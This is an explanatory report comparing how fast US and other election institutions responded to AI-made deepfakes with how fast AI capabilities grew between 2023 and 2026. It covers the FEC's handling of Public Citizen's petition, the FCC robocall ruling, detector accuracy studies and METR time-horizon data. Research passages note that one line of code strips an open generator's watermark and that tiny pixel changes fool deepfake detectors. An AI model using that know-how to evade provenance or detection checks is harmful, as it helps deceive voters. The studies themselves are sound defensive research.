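# How fast election institutions adapted to AI, compared with how fast AI changed

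## What is being compared and how response times are counted

In 2023 and 2024, election commissions, regulators, legislatures, courts and technology companies had to decide what to do about AI-made images, audio and video of political candidates. The time they took varied widely, even within one country. On January 21, 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received automated calls that imitated President Joe Biden's voice. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telephone services, confirmed 18 days later, on February 8, that an existing law on automated calls covers AI voices, according to its *Forfeiture Order* (2024) against the consultant behind the calls. The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces federal campaign finance law, received a petition about deceptive AI campaign ads on July 13, 2023, and voted on it 434 days later, on September 19, 2024,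 according to its *Commission approves Notification of Disposition, Interpretive Rule on artificial intelligence* (2024).

The two figures are only partly comparable. The FCC's count starts from an incident, and the FEC's starts from a written request. The outcomes also differ, since the FCC decided that a law applied, while the FEC decided not to start writing a new rule. Comparing a dozen institutions in several countries requires consistent definitions and one way of counting. Every day count is the difference between two published dates.

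### Synthetic media and deepfakes

Synthetic media are images, audio or video that someone has made or altered with AI or other digital tools. Much of it is harmless, such as an AI-drawn campaign poster or a virtual news presenter. A deepfake is synthetic media that realistically shows a real person saying or doing something they did not. Voice cloning, the technique behind the New Hampshire calls, uses a recording of someone's voice to generate new speech that sounds like them. A deepfake with a large label is still a deepfake, which matters because some laws allow labelled deepfakes and others forbid deepfakes with or without a label.

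Published definitions of deepfakes differ on whether AI must be involved. The dictionary definition that the FCC quotes in its order requires a convincing alteration that misrepresents someone, and does not mention AI. The Regulatory Review's *Artificial Intelligence in Political Campaigns* describes deepfakes as realistic AI-generated visual or audio content. A law that used the second definition would not cover a clip that an editor spliced by hand, though the first definition does.

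### Who can make rules, and what the rules can compel

The word "rule" covers measures of very different strength. A rule is binding if breaking it carries a legal penalty. Several of the best-known responses to election deepfakes were not binding, or only confirmed that an older binding rule applied.

| Measure | Who issues it | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure law | Legislature | Campaigns may use synthetic media only with a label saying so |
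| Prohibition | Legislature | Nobody may publish certain election deepfakes, with or without a label |
| Binding regulation | Election commission or regulator, within powers it already has | Whatever those powers allow, with penalties |
| Declaratory ruling | US agency | Obedience to an existing law, which the agency formally decides covers a particular case |
| Interpretive rule | US agency | Nothing new; the agency states how it reads existing law |
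| Injunction | Court | Officials must stop enforcing a law, sometimes before any trial |
| Company policy or pledge | Platform or AI developer | Labels, removals or account bans on the company's own service |

A declaratory ruling can have force without creating new law. Under the FCC's *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024), anyone who makes an automated call with an AI voice needs the recipient's prior consent, except in an emergency or when an exemption applies. The FCC's chair added that state attorneys general could seek damages from callers who ignored this. The FEC instead issued an interpretive rule, which does not carry the force of law, as the political consultants' trade association pointed out in AAPC's *FEC Issues No New Rulemaking in the use of AI*. The commission can still punish fraud under the statute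 it was interpreting, as it could before the rule.

Legislatures have the widest reach because they can put duties on campaigns, private citizens and platforms. Singapore's law on online falsehoods, for instance, lets authorities order corrections or takedowns. Platforms that refuse face fines of up to one million Singapore dollars, according to *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation*, a survey by CIVICUS, an international alliance of civil society groups. Courts mostly act later, when someone challenges a law or a prosecutor brings a case.

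Companies can act on millions of posts, or reverse a decision, without waiting for anyone's approval. CIVICUS found that most of what outsiders know about platform measures comes from the platforms, and that only Meta released any results, which were limited. YouTube's labels depended on uploaders being honest. So although the date of a company announcement is usually easy to establish, it is often hard to tell when anyone first enforced the policy.

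### Five dates for each case

Each case has up to five dates:

- **Trigger.** The dated event from which the response is timed: a tool's release, a first known incident, or a formal request to act.
- **First formal decision.** A vote, a ruling, the passage or signing of a law, or the publication of a company policy.
- **Taking effect.** The day from which people have to comply, or from which an agency's stated reading applies.
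- **First enforcement.** The first penalty or court order under the measure.
- **Reversal.** The withdrawal, suspension, striking down or substantial weakening of the measure after its announcement.

Response time is the number of days from the trigger to the first formal decision. Enforcement lag is the number of days from the date a rule takes effect to its first enforcement. Many cases have only two or three of the five dates. A missing date is also informative, since a law with no enforcement date may have deterred everyone, or prosecutors may have ignored it.

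A formal refusal counts as a decision, but a request for public comments does not, because it commits the institution to nothing. The FEC, for example, invited comments 34 days after receiving the petition and then declined to write a regulation. Counting the invitation would give it a response time of 34 days, while counting neither step would leave it with no response time.

Decisions can also have more than one date. The FCC adopted its robocall ruling on February 2, 2024 and released it on February 8, when it took effect, so its response took either 12 or 18 days, depending on which date is used. Response times here run to the date the institution later gives for its decision, which for the FCC is February 8. The FEC voted on its interpretive rule, *Fraudulent Misrepresentation of Campaign Authority* (2024), on September 19, and the rule took effect on September 26. Its response time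 is counted to the vote.

The choice of trigger affects the measured response time much more than any of this. In an invented country, a company releases a voice-cloning tool on March 1, 2023. The first fake recording of a candidate spreads on October 2, 2023. A citizens' group petitions the election commission on January 10, 2024, and the commission adopts a labelling rule on April 9, 2024.

| Trigger chosen | Date | Response time |
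|---|---|---|
| Release of the tool | March 1, 2023 | 405 days |
| First incident | October 2, 2023 | 190 days |
| Formal request | January 10, 2024 | 90 days |

Depending on the starting date, a critic can accurately say this commission took more than a year, and its press office can accurately say three months. Counting from the tool's release measures whether the institution looked ahead. Counting from the request measures only how quickly it handles paperwork after someone else has spotted the problem, and makes institutions look faster if nobody petitioned them until late. The first known incident is often the fairest starting point, though identifying it depends on journalists having noticed.

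Suppose the rule takes effect on May 9, the country votes on June 2, and the commission issues its first fine on August 17. The enforcement lag is 100 days, and the fine comes 76 days after the vote. If a court suspends the rule on November 25, it will have been in force for 200 days. A single figure for "how long it took" would leave out most of this.

When both US agencies are timed from the same event, the size of the gap changes, but the FEC is still slower. Counting from the New Hampshire calls, the FEC took 242 days and the FCC took 18. The FCC had already opened an inquiry into AI and automated calls on November 16, 2023, 66 days before the calls went out. The FEC's figure could also be longer, because the commission had already declined an earlier request when the advocacy group Public Citizen filed its petition in July 2023.

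Institutions that never acted must be counted too. Suppose five countries' commissions receive the same petition on the same day. Two decide, after 90 and 110 days, and three never do. The average for the two that decided is 100 days, but most of the group did nothing. If institutions that gave up were left out, the record would look better as more of them did so. The three commissions have no response time, but the days that passed without a decision can still be counted. Abandoned attempts also belong in the record. In 2024, for example, Australia's government introduced a bill to give the media regulator powers over misinformation, including deepfakes, then withdrew it because of free-speech concerns and a lack of political support, CIVICUS reports.

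### Why 2023 and 2024 make a useful test

Convincing fakes had recently become cheap. According to CIVICUS, generative AI tools had been on the market for little more than a year when the 2024 campaigns began. Midjourney produced realistic images, ElevenLabs sold multilingual voice cloning, and ordinary phone users had face-swapping apps. The fake Biden call required an acquaintance's help, publicly available software and $150, according to *Statement of Commissioner Geoffrey Starks* (Starks, 2024). Many of these tools reached many countries within a short period, so differences in response time are probably due more to the institutions than to the technology each one faced.

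With an election, it is clear whether a response came before the vote, whereas in most areas of technology policy it is hard to say when a rule is too late. CIVICUS counts 74 national elections in 2024, many of them on dates that no regulator could move. Although the FCC took only 18 days to respond, its ruling came 16 days after New Hampshire voted on January 23, so it could protect later contests but not the one the calls had targeted.

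Elections may also be an easier case than most. Commissions and election laws already existed, the date of the next vote was public, and the politicians who write laws were likely targets. Response times from 2023 and 2024 may therefore overstate how quickly governments can respond when a technology has no obvious regulator and no deadline.

### The pacing problem

The pacing problem is the claim that technology changes faster than the law and institutions that govern it. The name is associated with Arizona State University, where the legal scholar Gary Marchant and two colleagues ran "The Pacing Project" and published a book from it, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011). Marchant's chapter makes two separate claims, that computing power and biological knowledge have grown exponentially and that US legislatures,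 agencies and courts have become slower in recent decades. One of his examples is an air-pollution statute in which Congress told the environmental regulator to update an ozone standard periodically but tied compliance requirements to that standard without allowing for changes to it.

Larry Downes, a business consultant, had already made a similar point. Selby (2010), reviewing *Larry Downes, The Laws of Disruption*, traces it to a 1998 book in which "social, political, and economic systems" change incrementally while technology changes exponentially. By 2009 the list of slow systems also included legal ones, according to the wording quoted in Technology Liberation Front's *Even Chinese Communists Understand the Fundamental Law of Disruption* (2011). Marchant responded to this gap by proposing faster rule-making, expiry dates for laws and compulsory reviews, whereas Downes, as Selby notes,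 wanted governments to add a few protections for individuals and otherwise leave the internet alone.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, made an older argument in a 1980 book. Early in a technology's life, people can control it but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they know enough, "control has become costly and slow", in words that Genus and Stirling (2018) quote in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. This dilemma seems different from the pacing problem, because a legislature that could pass laws overnight would have solved the pacing problem but would still know too little about a new technology's harms. The remedies that Genus and Stirling find in his work include keeping options open and choosing technologies whose errors people can correct. Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological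 Determinism* (2018) therefore seems wrong both to treat the dilemma as the pacing problem restated and to take pre-emptive control as its implied remedy.

A short response time is therefore not good in itself. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem for today's general-purpose AI as an "evidence dilemma", in which governments may entrench measures that do not work if they act too early, or leave people exposed if they wait for conclusive data.

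The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews some forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds that controls usually lagged behind new technology and then largely caught up. The article adds the condition that the environment must be forgiving enough for the delay not to cause sudden or irreversible damage. Elections are not very forgiving in this sense, because regulators who catch up in the month after a vote are too late to affect it.

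A commission that writes no new rule may not be late if existing law already covers the problem. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that general legal principles, many of them centuries old, can already deal with online deepfakes, and that special statutes tend to be brittle and to protect established companies. The FEC reasoned similarly when it called its fraud statute "technology neutral". The legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses, however, argued in a 2007 article that technology-neutral drafting may treat existing technologies properly but does not keep working as technology changes. Which view is right about election deepfakes depends partly on whether anyone managed to use the old laws against them, and the date of first enforcement is better evidence of that than the date of the decision.

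## How fast AI changed between 2023 and 2026

The speed at which a technology improved is much harder to establish than the date of a vote or a ruling. Nobody publishes a yearly score for how convincing deepfakes are, so the nearest substitutes are the order in which new tools reached the public and the scores of detection software on the fakes people made. AI in general has a measured growth rate, though it comes mostly from programming tasks.

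### The tools

Voice cloning became available to the public in early 2023. A user needed a recording of the target and some text for the clone to read aloud. Cloning was soon cheap as well, and the fake Biden call cost $150.

Photorealistic images came the same year. Someone who could not draw or edit photographs could type a description into a tool such as Midjourney, get a picture that looked like a photograph, and try again if something looked wrong. The picture rarely had to look real up close. *Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied 232 images from political incidents on social media, including real photographs that people had claimed were fake. Of the 232 images, 46.1% were 720p and 40.5% were 480p, partly because platforms often shrink uploads. Most of the fake images dated from 2023 and 2024.

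In 2024, OpenAI announced Sora, which generates video from a written description. In a second sample of 173 political videos, Lin and colleagues found that the proportion of deepfakes rose from 18.5% for 2018–2020 to 30.6% for 2024. They attribute the rise to easier tools such as Sora 2, but Sora 2 came out in 2025, too late to produce fakes for the 2024 elections. Face-swapping apps and cloned audio laid over real footage seem more likely explanations. About three-quarters of the videos were shorter than a minute, which Lin and colleagues link to the difficulty of generating long, realistic ones.

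In 2025 and 2026, video generators added matching sound and the likenesses of real people. Forgers had previously needed to clone the voice, make the pictures and sync the lips separately. The newer tools could do all three from one request, so the main obstacle became the companies' own restrictions. *CivicBench* (Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues, 2026) reports that commercial services mark their videos and block many requests to depict real politicians.

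Open models, which anyone can download, are harder to restrict. Cakiroglu and colleagues note that open video models run on a single consumer graphics card, and that editing one line of code removes the watermark from one open image generator. They gave eight open video models the same 1,350 written descriptions. At the settings they chose, most clips lasted about two seconds and the longest about five, so home users still got shorter clips than commercial customers. But misuse can start quickly. Within about a day of one open video model's release, a community that makes intimate videos of real people without their consent had adopted it, which left regulators about a day to act beforehand.

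### Detection

Better detection could have made up for some of this, because an election commission that could reliably spot fakes would not need to know who made them. South Korea had an official program for detecting them. But developers had mostly trained and tested detectors on laboratory fakes, which often show clear, frontal faces and have been compressed and edited much less than social media posts.

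Researchers therefore began to build tests from fakes in circulation. One of them, Deepfake-Eval-2024, collects examples from across the web, only a small share of them political. Lin and colleagues used only political incidents, from 2018 to September 2025. Their annotators labeled each item as real or fake using evidence from news media or fact-checkers.

Their main measure is the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher "fake" score than a randomly chosen real item. A perfect detector gets 100%, and guessing gets 50%.

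| Type of detector | Number tested | Best AUC, images | Best AUC, videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic | 12 | 74.78% | 73.67% |
| From a US defence research programme | 3 | 57.23% | 65.95% |
| Commercial | 9 for images, 3 for videos | 96.15% | 77.98% |
| Chatbots and similar models that accept images | 10 | 96.63% | 85.28% |

The best commercial tools and chatbots did well on images, but four of the nine commercial image tools got fewer than 65% of the images right. Several companies advertised accuracy above 98 or 99%. All three commercial video tools were less accurate than a program that calls every video fake. Such a program would be useless on a platform where most political posts are real, but it would have been right about 81.5% of the time on this sample, because most of the videos were fake.

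OpenAI's GPT-5 scored highest on both images and videos, but Lin and colleagues point out that paid chatbots can look things up online. Journalists had already investigated these well-known incidents, so GPT-5 may sometimes have found the answer online instead of working it out from the image or video.

The defence programme's detectors are the best evidence of how quickly detectors go out of date. Their developers had trained them on output from a limited set of generators, and the programme had since ended. Lin and colleagues conclude that detectors only a few years old appear "largely obsolete". This is a rough guide at best, because the study covered three detectors and a few hundred mostly American items.

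Cakiroglu and colleagues ran a slightly different test, using fakes that show invented politicians. They compared 10,800 generated clips with 2,632 real ones from sources such as the White House and the US Senate. Published detectors, which had been trained on a general collection of videos, had AUCs between 44.8% and 78.1%. They also flagged 10.6% to 15.1% of the real footage as fake, although the researchers had set the threshold to aim for 5%.

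The detectors scored much worse when someone deliberately tried to fool them. Cakiroglu and colleagues changed each pixel by at most one step on a brightness scale of 0 to 255, which is very hard to see. Detectors not designed to resist such tampering then missed nearly every generated clip. The same method, applied to real clips, made four detectors flag nearly all of them as fake, which could help a politician disown real footage.

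Detection has improved too. Cakiroglu and colleagues' own detector, Tau-Anchor, reached an AUC of 94.1%. When fakes were altered by up to two brightness steps, it still flagged 66.8% of them, while the best published detector flagged 28.9%. But it missed about a third of the altered fakes, so an official could not treat its result as proof.

### METR's time horizon

The usual source for AI's rate of progress is METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its "time horizon" measures the difficulty of the tasks AI can do by how long they take human experts. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and software scores the results.

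METR next fits a curve that gives the agent's chance of success on a task of any length. In simplified form:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here *t* is the time a human needs for the task, *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the 50% time horizon, since the formula gives one half when *t* equals *h*. If *h* is 60 minutes and *b* is 1, the agent has an 80% chance of success on a 15-minute task and a 20% chance on a 4-hour task. The horizon is measured in human working time, and agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete.

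METR calculates the doubling time by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of each leading model's horizon, plotted against its release date. If the line rises from 30 minutes to 2 hours in 260 days, the horizon has doubled twice, so the doubling time is 130 days.

In March 2025, METR first estimated a doubling about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) repeated the calculation in January 2026 after expanding its task set from 170 to 228 tasks. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals where METR gives them.

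| Models in the fit | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, expanded tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The doubling time for models since 2023, 131 days, best fits the period of the election rules. At that rate, the 434 days the FEC took to handle its petition cover a little more than three doublings. The estimates depend a good deal on the choice of tasks, though. The new tasks lowered METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made progress look about 20% faster.

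METR's time horizon is useful for comparing institutions with AI as a whole, but it doesn't measure how convincing a deepfake a campaign faced in a given month. METR's tasks do not involve faking a face or a voice, and a model could double its horizon without getting any better at either. The 2023 versions of GPT-4 have horizons of under four minutes in METR's data, yet voice cloning was already good enough for the fake Biden call. Once a deepfake is good enough to fool people, a lower price may matter more to a forger than higher quality.

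There are also disputes about what the time horizon measures. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's data and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the growth after GPT-4 came from this easier range. But by late 2025 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had reached about 5 hours and 20 minutes, so models kept improving in the harder range too.

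The human completion times are uncertain too. METR had measured them for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in these times could shift the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The doubling time is therefore more reliable than the horizons, unless METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler could not test.

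A 50% success rate is also a low bar for real work. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks of about half an hour, up from under 10 minutes a year earlier. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares projections from METR's chart with figures on actual work inside AI companies. At 80% success, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. This gap is a strong objection to using the chart to predict when AI will do whole jobs. It matters less here because this comparison needs only a rate of change, but Naam also argues that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than projected between June and October 2026.

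### The latest figures

By 2026 the best models were nearly too capable for METR's tasks to measure. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, had predicted in January that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. In March she called that forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). METR had just estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

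METR published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks on November 20, 2026. The full title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing the news site The Information, reports that leading models could now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time was about 110 days. METR's January figure was 89 days, but the tasks had changed, so the longer doubling time is not good evidence of a slowdown.

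Progress was less clear on work that needs judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Even on this task, newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 had moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in a year.

Two weeks earlier, on November 5, METR had released a study of whether progress was speeding up at Anthropic. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks faster than it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a central estimate of 1.9 times as fast and a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving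 Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026).

The result depends on how METR analysed the data. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other reasonable choices give figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. It guessed that AI's help with the research accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, but called this very uncertain.

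Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. The estimate comes from an index of benchmark scores, not from time horizons, so it does not imply that METR's doubling time has halved. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) says that Anthropic is developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, which is a broader claim than METR's evidence supports.

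### How often new models appeared

Counting new models is a cruder measure because companies decide which changes get a new version number, and those changes may be large or small. But the count does show how often people who oversee AI have to reassess it.

METR added seven new models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to its public log between February 3 and May 8, 2026, or about one every two weeks. These dates are when METR posted its measurements. The companies had released the models earlier.

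The pace continued into late 2026. METR logged OpenAI's GPT-5 on August 6, 2025. By November 20, 2026, 471 days later, OpenAI had released versions 5.1 to 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, an average of one new version number about every 79 days. Anthropic released at least three new versions of Claude Opus in the 336 days after METR logged Opus 4.5. METR could not keep up, since it typically needs at least one to two weeks to measure one model. By the summer of 2026, it had published no time horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5.

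## The US Federal Election Commission and the petition on deepfake ads

The FEC's structure makes inaction easy. The president nominates its six members and the Senate confirms them, with three from each major party. Any substantive decision needs four votes, so neither party can act alone, and a 3–3 vote changes nothing.

Public Citizen's petition concerned 52 U.S.C. 30124, a short provision of federal campaign finance law on "fraudulent misrepresentation of campaign authority". Its first part forbids candidates, their employees and their agents from pretending to speak or act for an opponent or another party in a way that damages them, for example by sending out offensive letters on an opponent's letterhead. The second part, which Congress added in 2002, forbids anyone from pretending to act for a candidate or party in order to raise money, as a con artist does when collecting donations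 in a party's name.

### Two petitions

In its *Petition for Rulemaking*, dated May 16, 2023, Public Citizen asked the FEC to specify that the first part applies when a campaign uses a deepfake of an opponent. Campaigns were already experimenting with AI tools. In April 2023 the Republican National Committee (RNC) released an ad made entirely of AI-generated scenes of a second Biden term. The ad disclosed this in small print that many viewers missed, according to *FEC moves toward potentially regulating AI deepfakes in campaign ads* (Swenson, 2023). In June, Florida Governor Ron DeSantis's presidential campaign shared AI-generated images of Donald Trump hugging Anthony Fauci, the infectious disease expert.

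The commissioners took up the petition on June 22, 37 days after Public Citizen filed it. They voted only on whether to invite public comments, and split 3–3 along party lines. Roll Call's *Group pushing FEC on deepfake ads submitting new petition* reported that the Republicans objected on technical grounds, because Public Citizen had cited the statute but not the regulation it wanted to change. Allen Dickerson, one of the three Republicans, also argued that the agency had no power over deepfake ads and that Congress should expand its authority. According to Gersony (2023), in *FEC says it doesn't have authority to regulate AI content*, Ellen Weintraub, a Democrat, replied that public comments often help settle such questions.

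Public Citizen filed again on July 13, this time naming the regulation and answering the objection about authority. In a letter the same day, about fifty Democratic members of Congress urged the commission to reconsider (Office of Senator Luján, 2023). On August 10 the commission voted 6–0 to invite comments, although Dickerson said he was still unconvinced that it had the authority.

The response time of 434 days is counted from the second petition, because a deadlock stopped the first without a majority refusing it. Counted from the first petition, the response time was 492 days.

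### Where the 434 days went

| Stage of the second petition | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Filing to the published invitation for comments | July 13 to August 16, 2023 | 34 |
| Comment period | August 16 to October 16, 2023 | 61 |
| End of comments to the first draft decision | October 16, 2023 to August 8, 2024 | 297 |
| First draft decision to the vote | August 8 to September 19, 2024 | 42 |

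More than two-thirds of the wait, 297 days, passed between the close of public comments and the day a commissioner first put a draft decision on the agenda. The commission had more than 2,000 comments to read, and its members may have been negotiating in private. But the fake Biden calls and the FCC's ruling on them both came during this period, and the FEC took no public step in response to either.

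The commission could work faster when its members agreed. At the same meeting on September 19, 2024, it approved binding regulations on using campaign money for candidates' security (FEC, 2024). The docket number, 2024-01, suggests that the project began that year, in which case it took at most 263 days. This rule was easier to write because much of it restated what the commissioners had already decided in individual cases.

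Weintraub argued that the commission could have issued a deepfake rule before the November 2024 election if it had reacted faster, according to The Regulatory Review. The security rule suggests she was right that there was enough time. But there were never four votes for a deepfake rule, so the commission might just have refused sooner.

### Speaking "for" an opponent

Most of the legal dispute was about what it means to speak "for" another candidate. In its second petition (2023), Public Citizen read the phrase broadly, arguing that a deepfake puts words in an opponent's mouth, so the campaign that made it is fraudulently speaking for that opponent to cause damage. The group accepted exceptions for parody and for prominently labeled deepfakes, because neither deceives the viewer.

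On the narrow reading, the law is only about who a message comes from. The RNC argued that the DeSantis campaign's images of Trump and Fauci, however misleading, did not break this law because the campaign had not claimed to be Trump's campaign or to act for it.

The commission's past cases mostly favour the narrow reading. Sean Cooksey, its Republican chairman in 2024, collected them in his *Concurring Statement of Chairman Sean J. Cooksey on Notification of Disposition*. In the 2000 election, a Republican campaign in California mailed a letter attacking its Democratic opponent on the local Democrats' letterhead and with their return address. Only very small print on the envelope's back flap identified the real sender, and the commission found reason to believe that the campaign had broken the law. In a 2014 case it reached the opposite conclusion about a website attacking a candidate named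 Aanestad, because nothing on the site suggested that Aanestad had made it. In 1993 it cleared a satirical mailer that attributed invented statements to a candidate, because a disclaimer identified the real source.

These cases fit some deepfakes better than others. If a campaign runs a fake clip of its opponent in an ad that carries its own name, viewers know who is speaking and are deceived only about the clip. The old cases suggest this is legal. If the campaign instead leaks the clip anonymously, as though someone had secretly recorded the opponent, nothing identifies the real source and Public Citizen's argument is much stronger. The commission could have drawn this line in a rule or in guidance. Weintraub wanted it to address similar questions, such as what role disclaimers play and whether a deepfake must be "deliberately deceptive" to break the law.

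Cooksey also cited bills in Congress that would give the FEC power over deceptive AI ads as evidence that it did not yet have that power. This argument is weaker than it looks, because two of the bills would have applied to any person who distributed certain deceptive AI content, whereas the petition concerned only candidates and their agents. Congress might want the wider power whether or not the commission already had the narrower one.

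His other objections would have applied even if the commission had clear authority. He thought it lacked the expertise to write technical rules, and that a ban on deceptive AI ads would restrict political speech because of its content, which US courts rarely allow. Robert Weissman, Public Citizen's president, had answered the free-speech objection in 2023 by arguing that deepfakes are fraud, and that the First Amendment does not protect fraud. The commission would still have to decide which deepfakes count as fraud, and the Institute for Free Speech, an advocacy group, commented that even the Trump and Fauci images required too much context to judge.

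Cooksey also wrote that the dangers were still mostly theoretical, because campaigns had made little use of AI and people could still recognise much of its output. His evidence that people could recognise it came from the petition of July 2023 and a comment of October 2023, which were between 11 and 14 months old by the time of the vote. The commission had taken so long to decide that its own record was out of date, though Cooksey's claim that campaigns had made little use of AI was better supported.

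### What the interpretive rule changed

In the first draft decision, *Artificial Intelligence in Campaign Ads*, the three Republicans (Cooksey, Dickerson and Trainor, 2024) proposed rejecting the petition, mainly because the commission "lacks the statutory authority" to write the rule. The commission twice postponed a vote on the draft in August. On September 10, Dickerson and Trainor joined two Democrats, Shana Broussard and Dara Lindenbaum, in proposing a compromise. The commission would still reject the petition, but without the statement about authority, and would issue an interpretive rule.

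On September 19 the commission approved both documents by 5 votes to 1, with Weintraub against. AAPC reports an earlier vote at that meeting, 3 to 1 with two abstentions, and describes it as the commission's refusal to write new rules. The FEC needs four votes to make such a decision, so the earlier vote was probably a failed attempt to pass the Republicans' own draft.

The interpretive rule is about two pages long. In the text put to the vote, Broussard, Dickerson and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretive Rule Regarding 52 U.S.C. 30124*, explain that the old law applies whether someone commits the fraud with AI, a forged signature or any other means. They add that the rule does not bind even the commission. The position afterwards was roughly this:

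| Situation | Position after September 2024 |
|---|---|
| A campaign uses AI to send a damaging message that pretends to come from its opponent | Illegal, as before |
| Anyone uses a cloned voice to raise money while pretending to act for a candidate | Illegal, as before |
| A campaign's ad, under its own name, shows a deepfake of its opponent | Undecided, left to individual cases |
| An independent group or a private citizen publishes a deepfake of a candidate without asking for money | Outside this law |
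| A campaign uses AI images without a label | No federal rule requires a label for AI |

The law did not address independent groups, and this was already a practical problem. In 2023 Never Back Down, a group that supported DeSantis but was legally separate from his campaign, ran an ad with a clone of Trump's voice. Public Citizen acknowledged that even the rule it asked for would not have covered the ad.

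Public Citizen called the outcome a failure. When the draft appeared, Weissman complained in Public Citizen's *FEC's Spineless 'Compromise' Proposal Leaves U.S. Elections Vulnerable* that it resolved "a question that was never in doubt". This seems fair, because nobody in the dispute had argued that impersonating an opponent becomes legal if it is done with AI. Weissman did see one advantage in the compromise, which was that it left open whether a campaign's deepfake of its opponent breaks the law. Public Citizen planned to bring complaints when suitable examples appeared.

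Lindenbaum and Broussard defended the result in a joint statement (2024), saying it provided bipartisan clarity at a critical time before the election. They called it "a small piece of the puzzle" and looked to Congress and the states for more. The result came 47 days before the vote and left open the main question for a campaign lawyer deciding whether to approve a deepfake of an opponent.

### The bills in Congress

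Commissioners on both sides had said that Congress should act. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Campaign Finance Policy* (2024) lists twelve bills from the 2023–24 Congress that would have required labels or reporting, or banned certain deepfakes, in federal campaigns or elections. The REAL Political Advertisements Act would have required the FEC to write detailed rules on AI disclaimers. The Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act would have banned knowingly distributing materially deceptive AI media of candidates to influence an election.

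The Senate Rules Committee approved some of these proposals, including a bill, approved in May 2024, that would require disclaimers on certain AI-generated political ads. Representatives Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Brian Fitzpatrick, a Republican, introduced another bill in the week of the FEC's vote. Common Dreams' *'Spineless': Democracy Watchdog Condemns FEC Refusal to Act on Election Deepfakes* reports that both acknowledged it was a long shot, though Schiff called it "modest" and hoped to attach it to a must-pass bill. None of these bills became law, and they lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

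There is little sign that the next Congress got further. In July 2026 Representatives Mike Lawler, a Republican, and Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, asked the FEC for help with AI, according to CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day, the nation's campaign finance regulator can't enforce the law*. Gottheimer had also signed the letter to the commission three years earlier, but this time the FEC could not have voted on the request.

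### Nineteen months without a quorum

The FEC had chosen to deal with deepfakes case by case. When it made that choice, Cooksey wrote, it had not yet considered any enforcement case or request for advice involving AI. About seven months later, it lost the ability to decide cases, which this approach depended on.

Around the end of April 2025, the commission fell below four members, the minimum it needs to hold meetings, issue advisory opinions and approve enforcement. President Trump had fired Weintraub, and two Republicans had resigned. Trainor left five months later to run for Congress. *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that only Broussard and Lindenbaum remained. The staff kept publishing campaign finance reports and flagging errors, but nobody could open an investigation or impose a penalty.

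The commission had lacked a quorum before, but never for as long as these 19 months. The gap covered most of the 2026 midterm campaign, including election day on November 3. By December more than 300 enforcement matters were pending, and about a third were close to the five-year limit for seeking civil penalties. The interpretive rule remained in place throughout, but the commission could not enforce it without a quorum. No date of first enforcement is known.

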